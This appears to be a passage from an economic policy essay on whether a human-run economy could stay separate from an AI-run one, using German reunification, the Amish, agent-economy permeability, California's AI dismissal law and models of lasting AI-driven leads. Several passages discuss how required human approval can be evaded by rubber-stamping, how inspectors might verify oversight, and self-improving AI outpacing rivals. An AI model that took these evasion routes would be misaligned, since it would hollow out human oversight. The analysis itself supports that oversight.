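This help did political harm. Dornbusch and Wolf (1992) described eastern Germany as "a welfare colony" of its neighbour, where support for the market economy had given way to cynicism. But the help paid for more than consumption. Burda and Hunt point out that the transfers roughly equalled total investment in the region, which included a telephone network better than most in Europe.

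An AI-run economy could afford this kind of help more easily. If its output were ten times that of the human economy beside it, transferring 3 per cent of that output would raise the human economy's income by 30 per cent. But East Germans had a claim to their transfers as citizens and voters of the richer state, and people who had lost their influence over the AI-run economy would not.

More than a million people, or 6 per cent of East Germany's population, moved west between 1989 and 1991. Economists disagree about the effect of wages on this migration. Akerlof and colleagues surveyed East German workers and found that few would leave for better pay alone, but many would if they couldn't find a job. They concluded that high eastern wages would increase migration by causing unemployment. Burda and Hunt later studied where people had moved, and their results suggest that high wages kept people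 in the East despite the unemployment. Actual moves are better evidence than survey answers, but the survey may have been right about the first months.

West German firms welcomed workers from the East because the West German economy was growing by about 5 per cent a year in 1990 and 1991. AI-run firms that suddenly gained millions of customers could run more copies of their existing AI workers instead of hiring people, if they had enough compute. People who lost their jobs in the human-run economy would then be less likely to find work in the AI-run one.

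### Why the East never fully caught up

East German workers produced 44 per cent as much as western ones in 1991 and 70 per cent as much in 1994. Part of this improvement came from firms dismissing their least productive staff, and part may have come from workers finding better employers. Findeisen, Lee and colleagues (2024) find in *Transforming Institutions* that the early growth in eastern wages coincided with rapid movement of workers between workplaces within the East.

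Progress then slowed sharply. By 2000, eastern German productivity had reached only 73 per cent of the western level, and Mertens and Mueller (2020) found that output per worker was still 20 per cent lower thirty years after reunification. The East had the same laws and currency as the West, and people and money could move freely between them.

*Total Factor Productivity Convergence in German States since Reunification* finds that the best explanations for the productivity gap between eastern and western Germany are that the East has few managers and start-ups and that its firms differ in size from western ones. It also reports that eastern industry uses more capital per worker than western industry, so a lack of machinery doesn't explain the gap.

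If a shortage of managers held East Germany back for decades, the owners of an AI-run firm could avoid this by copying an AI manager into every new branch. A poor region might then catch up much faster than East Germany did. But its firms would have become AI-run, so the region could recover even if its human-run firms did not.

### What the Amish buy from outside

The Old Order Amish number about 400,000, mostly in the United States, and their population has roughly doubled every twenty years. Their economy has grown, though its share of American output is tiny. Most of their children choose to join the church as adults, even though they could leave for a richer life.

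The Amish rely on the surrounding economy for many goods and services. They usually refuse to own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid, but many hire drivers, and their workshops run on diesel engines and compressed air. They buy the engines, the steel and much of their cloth from non-Amish companies. They also use ordinary hospitals, often paying the bills from a community fund.

The Amish earn money by selling goods and labor to outsiders. Farming was once their main work, but farmland near the largest settlements has become too expensive for many young families. Many men now build furniture or houses for other people, and in northern Indiana a large number work in factories that make recreational vehicles.

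Their way of life therefore depends on the price of what they sell relative to the price of land. Suppose a field costs as much as 200 handmade tables. If rich neighbours triple the price of land but only double the price of handmade tables, the field will cost 300 tables, and a furniture maker will have to work 50% longer to buy it. An AI-run economy nearby could make land much more expensive while machines made tables that few buyers could tell from handmade ones.

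The Amish also rely on the American government. Police and courts protect their property, and the army defends the country, though the Amish refuse to serve in it. In 1965, Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security taxes because they look after their own elderly. In 1972, the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not force Amish children to attend school beyond the eighth grade.

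These exemptions burden other Americans very little because the Amish are only about one in a thousand of the population. The officials and judges who grant them also answer to human voters. A human economy of a hundred million people would need much more land from its neighbour and a much larger exception to its neighbour's rules. The Amish example shows that a small community can prosper beside a stronger economy that tolerates it, but it is weak evidence that a whole country could do the same.

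### A neighbour whose growth doesn't slow

In all these cases, the richer economy grew by only a few per cent a year, which gave the other side time to learn from it. Suppose a less advanced economy closes 5 per cent of the gap in productivity each year by copying its neighbour's methods. If its neighbour's productivity grows by a steady rate g, the two economies eventually settle at a fixed ratio:

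follower's productivity / leader's productivity = 0.05/(0.05 + g)

If the leader grows by 2 per cent a year, the follower settles at 71 per cent of the leader's productivity. If the leader grows by 20 per cent a year, the follower settles at 20 per cent of that level. The follower would still be getting richer quickly, since its productivity would also be growing by 20 per cent a year. But this assumes that people could understand and use what AI systems had invented, which would presumably get harder as the gap widened.

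A human economy that closed itself off completely from an AI-run neighbour would fall behind much faster than Japan fell behind the West. The West took about half a century to cut the price of cotton cloth by three-quarters, roughly a fourfold lead in productivity. If the closed economy grew by 0.4 per cent a year, the higher estimate for old Japan, and its neighbour grew by 20 per cent, the neighbour would gain a fourfold lead in about eight years.

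## Whether a boundary between the two economies could be kept

A human economy could stay separate from an AI-run one only if something limited what passed between them. *Virtual Agent Economies* uses the term "permeability" for how much events in an economy of AI agents can affect the human economy, and vice versa. The paper also distinguishes agent economies that people design from those that grow unplanned as firms adopt agents. Either kind can have high or low permeability, which gives four possibilities, each illustrated here.

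| | Open to the human economy | Sealed off |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Licensed agents sell to the public under special rules | Researchers test agents in a simulated market |
| Spontaneous | Agents join existing markets | Agents trade among themselves because people find them too hard to deal with |

The paper expects agents to join existing markets unless governments and companies do something to prevent it.

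### The case for a partial barrier

The main reason to insulate the human economy from AI agents is their speed. Agents can make thousands of decisions before anyone notices a fault, so a crash among them could spread to ordinary businesses, much as the flash crash of 2010 spread from futures to shares. Insulation would also limit the harm from bad conduct. If agents cheated each other in a sealed market, researchers could learn from it without people losing money.

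*Virtual Agent Economies* points out that a fully sealed market would be useless because nobody outside could buy anything from it. The paper therefore looks for partial barriers, such as a separate currency for agents. If agents could exchange at most 1 million a day of this currency for ordinary money, a panicked attempt to exchange 100 million would take 100 days, giving regulators time to act. But if pension funds had bought the currency, pensioners would be poorer on the first day, however little was exchanged.

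Another barrier is proof of personhood, a credential showing that a unique human is behind an account. Without it, anyone who set up a thousand fake accounts could collect a thousand shares of a payment meant for people. Iris scans could provide this proof, though people might still sell or lend their credentials.

These barriers are all digital, but the data centres would still use the same land and power grid as everyone else. A separate currency would not stop AI-run firms from outbidding people for land or electricity.

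Permeability depends on what everyone does, so no single company or government controls it. If 99 of a country's 100 banks refuse to open accounts for agents and one accepts them, the agents can use that bank to pay customers of all the others. Each bank that refuses loses business and, on its own, does little to keep the two economies separate. The paper concludes that people could change permeability only by acting together, and that because this is difficult, an open agent economy is the likely outcome.

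### What each measure would protect

Governments could make everyone act together by law. The measures they might use protect different things.

| Measure | What it would mainly protect | How firms could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs or quotas on AI-made goods | Sales of human-run firms | Hire a nominal human manager |
| Reserved occupations | Jobs in those occupations | Have one professional sign the work of many AI systems |
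| Required human approval | Human control of certain decisions | Approve everything automatically |
| Limits on ownership | Land and companies | Lease instead of buying, or use a human front |
| Taxes on compute | Public revenue | Move data centres abroad |

To collect a tariff on AI-made goods, customs officers would have to identify them. They can test a shirt for cotton, but the cloth doesn't show whether a person or an AI system decided to make it. An AI-run mill could also sell its cloth to a human-run tailor, who would sew it into shirts and sell them as human-made. Customs officers already face similar tricks when they determine a product's country of origin, but in those cases they can check where the factory is. To find out who made a decision, they would have to rely on the firm's own records.

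A tax on compute would be easier to collect, because large data centres are hard to hide. But it could not keep human-run firms competitive for long. Suppose a job costs 10 if a person does it and 2 in compute. A tax of 400 per cent would make the costs equal, but if the price of compute halved, the tax would have to rise to 900 per cent. A lower tax would save few jobs but could raise a lot of money. If an AI-run economy produced 1,000 and spent a tenth of that on compute, a 30 per cent tax would raise up to 30, nearly a third of the output of a human economy that produced 100. To stop firms from avoiding the tax by moving abroad, the government would also have to tax the AI services they sold back into the country.

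Limits on ownership matter most if the main danger is that machines will outbid people for land. Iowa and several other American states already restrict who can own farmland. A law that only stopped AI systems from owning land would achieve little, because AI-run firms with human shareholders could still buy it. If the law also barred those firms from buying land, they could still take 99-year leases, or lend money to a farmer who agreed to follow their software's instructions. An effective law would have to cover the use of land as well as its ownership.

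### California's ban on dismissal by AI alone

Recent laws show how much human approval governments are willing to require. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026. Its sponsor had said it would be the first such law in the United States, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026).

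From 1 July 2027, California's *SB 947* (2026, reproduced by GovBuddy) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision using the system's data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate it, the employer may not use the system's output. The employer must also give the employee written notice, and she can ask for a description of her data. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reports an employee for frequent absence. If the reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't act on the report.

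Newsom had vetoed a version of the law in 2025 as overly broad (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). That version also covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and protected independent contractors as well as employees (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). Legislators narrowed the 2026 bill further in successive drafts (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). They dropped workers' right to sue, and the digest of the final text no longer mentions "deactivation", which is how app-based companies dismiss drivers. The law also exempts some defence and aviation work, and unions can waive it in exchange for other protections.

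The penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a proper review takes three hours of a manager's time and costs $180. If the state catches one violation in ten, skipping the review costs an employer only $50 on average. The penalty alone would deter such an employer only if the state caught more than 36 per cent of violations. Punitive damages and legal fees might worry a large company more, but courts can award them only if the labour commissioner or a prosecutor brings a case. Those officials would have many employers to watch. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90 per cent of American managers said they had at least one tool for automated management, compared with 79 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in Japan.

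The law would change very little at Andon Market, where people reviewed the AI manager Luna's first dismissal before carrying it out. From July 2027, they would also have to send a notice. Luna could still choose the stock, set prices and decide whom to hire. The law protects employees from careless dismissals but does not require people to run the business.

### Other rules that reserve decisions for people

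Two more California laws come closer to reserving whole occupations for people. Hospitals and clinics may use AI for advice but may not let it replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that lawyers may not fully hand over core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. These rules may protect patients and clients more than they protect jobs. A lawyer who used to write ten contracts a week could presumably still comply if she instead checked 80 written by AI, which would be the work of eight lawyers.

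Another law, SB 951, could help the state measure how quickly AI is replacing workers, though it does not reserve any decisions for humans. From January 2027, an employer that carries out a mass layoff because of AI or other automation must say so in the layoff notice and list the jobs and the type of technology. These notices will not cover AI-run firms that never hired anyone, since those firms have no workers to lay off.

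Since 2018, the European Union has restricted decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In 2023, its Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The ruling makes it harder to evade the restriction by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. A separate directive gives member states until December 2026 to require that a person decide whether to suspend or close a platform worker's account. California's legislators left out this protection.

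Company law also reserves some roles for humans. Delaware, the legal home of most of the largest American companies, requires every director of a corporation to be human. Britain requires each company to have at least one human director. AI systems can't own shares or land in their own name, because the law does not treat them as persons. In 2024, Utah prohibited its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

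These rules don't prevent a firm from being AI-run, since a human director could accept all of an AI system's recommendations. She would still have a legal duty to oversee the company, but it isn't clear how much oversight a court would expect. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an American limited liability company, which doesn't need a board, could commit itself to following software even after its last human member had left. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. For now, company law makes it likely that somebody will be answerable for what a firm does, even if an AI runs it.

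### Keeping human incomes without human managers

A government that mainly wanted people to have enough to live on might not need rules about who manages firms. Citizens who owned shares in AI-run firms, or received part of the profits through taxes, could live well even if AI made every business decision. Rules that protect human managers may do much less for incomes. For example, requiring an insurer with no employees to appoint one human director would provide only one salary.

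In his 2018 slides, Korinek lists three long-run policies for a world where people and machines compete for something scarce, such as land. A government could pay everyone a subsistence income, give people restricted property rights in what he calls a "human reservation", or steer technological progress. He doesn't elaborate on these policies, but his model can illustrate how a reservation might work.

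Suppose, as before, that there are 100 units of land and each machine does the work of four people. The government reserves 25 units for people, while machines own the rest and spend all their income on their own upkeep. If people farm the reserve by hand, it supports 25 of them. If they instead rent it to machines at the market rate and work for wages, their income supports about 52. People get about twice as much by renting the land out because machines make it more productive.

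The property rights would probably have to come with a ban on selling the property. In 1887, the US Congress began dividing Native American reservations into private plots that the owners could eventually sell, and it opened much of the remaining land to settlers. By 1934, Native American landholdings had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million.

People who have an income but no control also depend on whoever has control. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. During a budget crisis in 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Alaskans could still vote against him, but people who had lost their political influence as well as control over the companies they owned would have no such remedy.

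Steering technology is the only one of Korinek's options that could help keep human managers. A government might, for instance, fund tools that help managers make better decisions rather than systems that replace managers. But its companies would then have to compete with foreign companies that used those systems.

### Why each country might delegate first

Suppose countries A and B each produce 100 while people approve all major business decisions. A country that lets AI decide produces 10 more, but its citizens lose control that they value at 20. If only one country does this, it also takes 15 in business from the other.

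| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | A 100, B 100 | A 85, B 105 |
| A delegates | A 105, B 85 | A 90, B 90 |

A and B are each 5 better off if they delegate, whatever the other does. But if both delegate, each ends up with 90, whereas each would have had 100 if both had kept human approval.

The result depends on how much people value control. If they valued it at only 5, both countries would be better off delegating and would have nothing to negotiate. A government that thinks AI managers are safe would therefore see no reason for an agreement, even if its neighbour had the same information and disagreed.

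Whether the boundary could be kept also depends on how easily trade crosses it. If trade barriers prevented either country from taking business from the other, a country that delegated would gain 10 and lose 20, so neither would do it. But a country can put tariffs only on its own imports. If 4 of the 15 gained by taking the other country's business came from sales in that country and 11 from sales elsewhere, tariffs would stop only the 4. Delegating alone would then be worth 101, slightly more than the 100 each country has when neither delegates. To remove the temptation, the two countries would need other importing countries to impose tariffs too.

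The two countries could also agree to keep human approval, with each threatening to delegate if the other cheated. A country that delegated in secret would gain 5 a year until the other found out and did the same, and would then be 10 a year worse off than under the agreement. Even if the cheating went undetected for three years, the losses would cancel the gains within two years of discovery. The threat works only if the country that kept the agreement can still catch up.

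### When an early lead lasts

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, studies when a follower can no longer catch up. His model, also published by RAND, has two rival economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. One gets a head start of between three months and two years. After that, copying tends to close the gaps, while two other effects tend to widen them: using AI helps the leader improve it, and better AI gets used more. If hardware is plentiful and AI doesn't speed up its own development, the lead grows when

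learning from use × extra use from better AI > rate at which the quality gap closes × rate at which the usage gap closes

Suppose each gap would close at 20 per cent a year by itself, so the right-hand side is 0.04. Suppose also that the leader's income starts 10 per cent above the follower's, half because of better AI and half because of wider use. If both widening effects have a strength of 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01, and the lead shrinks to about 1 per cent in 20 years. If both have a strength of 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09, and the leader has twice the follower's income after 20 years.

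A shortage of hardware can also make a lead last. The leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, use them to run more AI, and learn from that use, while the follower can't afford to keep up.

Both economies in the model use AI, and the model includes no assumption about who manages their firms. But a country that required human approval would presumably use AI less widely and learn less from it, so it would probably be the follower.

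Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead was still growing after 20 years, but the leader was only about 30 per cent richer on average.

These shares depend heavily on the ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. For one parameter, better AI directly speeds up further improvement in more than 60 per cent of the range. Of the simulations with a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent had this kind of self-improving AI. If the draws were spread evenly, as he intended, the gap became that large in nearly 80 per cent of the simulations with self-improving AI and about 5 per cent of those without it. Whether a lead would last therefore depends mostly on whether AI can speed up its own development. The model also assumes that AI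 can replace all human labour and works reliably, which makes delegating look better than it might be.

### Whether the follower could act later

Sytsma also tested two medium-strength policies that begin only when the leader is already five times as rich. One restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research. The other uses standards, certification and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, and is the closest thing in the model to a trade barrier.

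| Policy | Hundredfold gap avoided, with self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting chips and research | 6% | 68% |
| Restricting market access | 0.6% | 15% |

The results without self-improving AI come from only about 80 simulations, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But these results suggest market barriers alone would do little at that stage. Restricting the rival's chips was more effective but may not be realistic, because a country with a fifth of its rival's income could do it only if it or its allies controlled part of the supply chain. Acting earlier worked better, especially against self-improving AI.

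In the two-country example, this weakens the threat to delegate later. If a country gained a lasting lead by delegating secretly, that country would keep its gains after the other found out. In that case, the agreement would have to let each side detect cheating before the lead became too large.

### What an agreement would have to verify

Sytsma recommends watching how fast each side expands its use of AI, how much it invests in hardware and how much its AI improves through use. He suggests these measures for monitoring rivals, but inspectors would need much the same information to enforce an agreement. Hardware is easiest to check, because large data centres show up in satellite images and chip makers keep sales records. Improvement through use is much harder to check, because the evidence is inside the companies that develop the AI.

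None of these measures shows who makes the decisions. A data centre looks the same from outside whether it answers homework questions or runs a steel company. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes tamper-proof records of everything agents do, which would help if firms registered all their agents. But a record that a manager approved a decision doesn't prove that she thought about it.

Inspectors could test a human reviewer by adding obviously bad proposals to the ones she reviews. If they added 20 and she approved 18, that would show her approval was a formality. But each country would have to let foreign inspectors interfere with its companies' decisions and see their plans, and few governments would agree to that.

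Governments might find it easier to limit compute than to determine whether a person or an AI made each decision. In the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers partly because satellites could count them. A limit on compute would slow the growth of AI-run firms in the countries that agreed to it. But it would also restrict human-run firms that use AI as a tool, and it would have to become stricter over time, because better software can do the same work with less compute.
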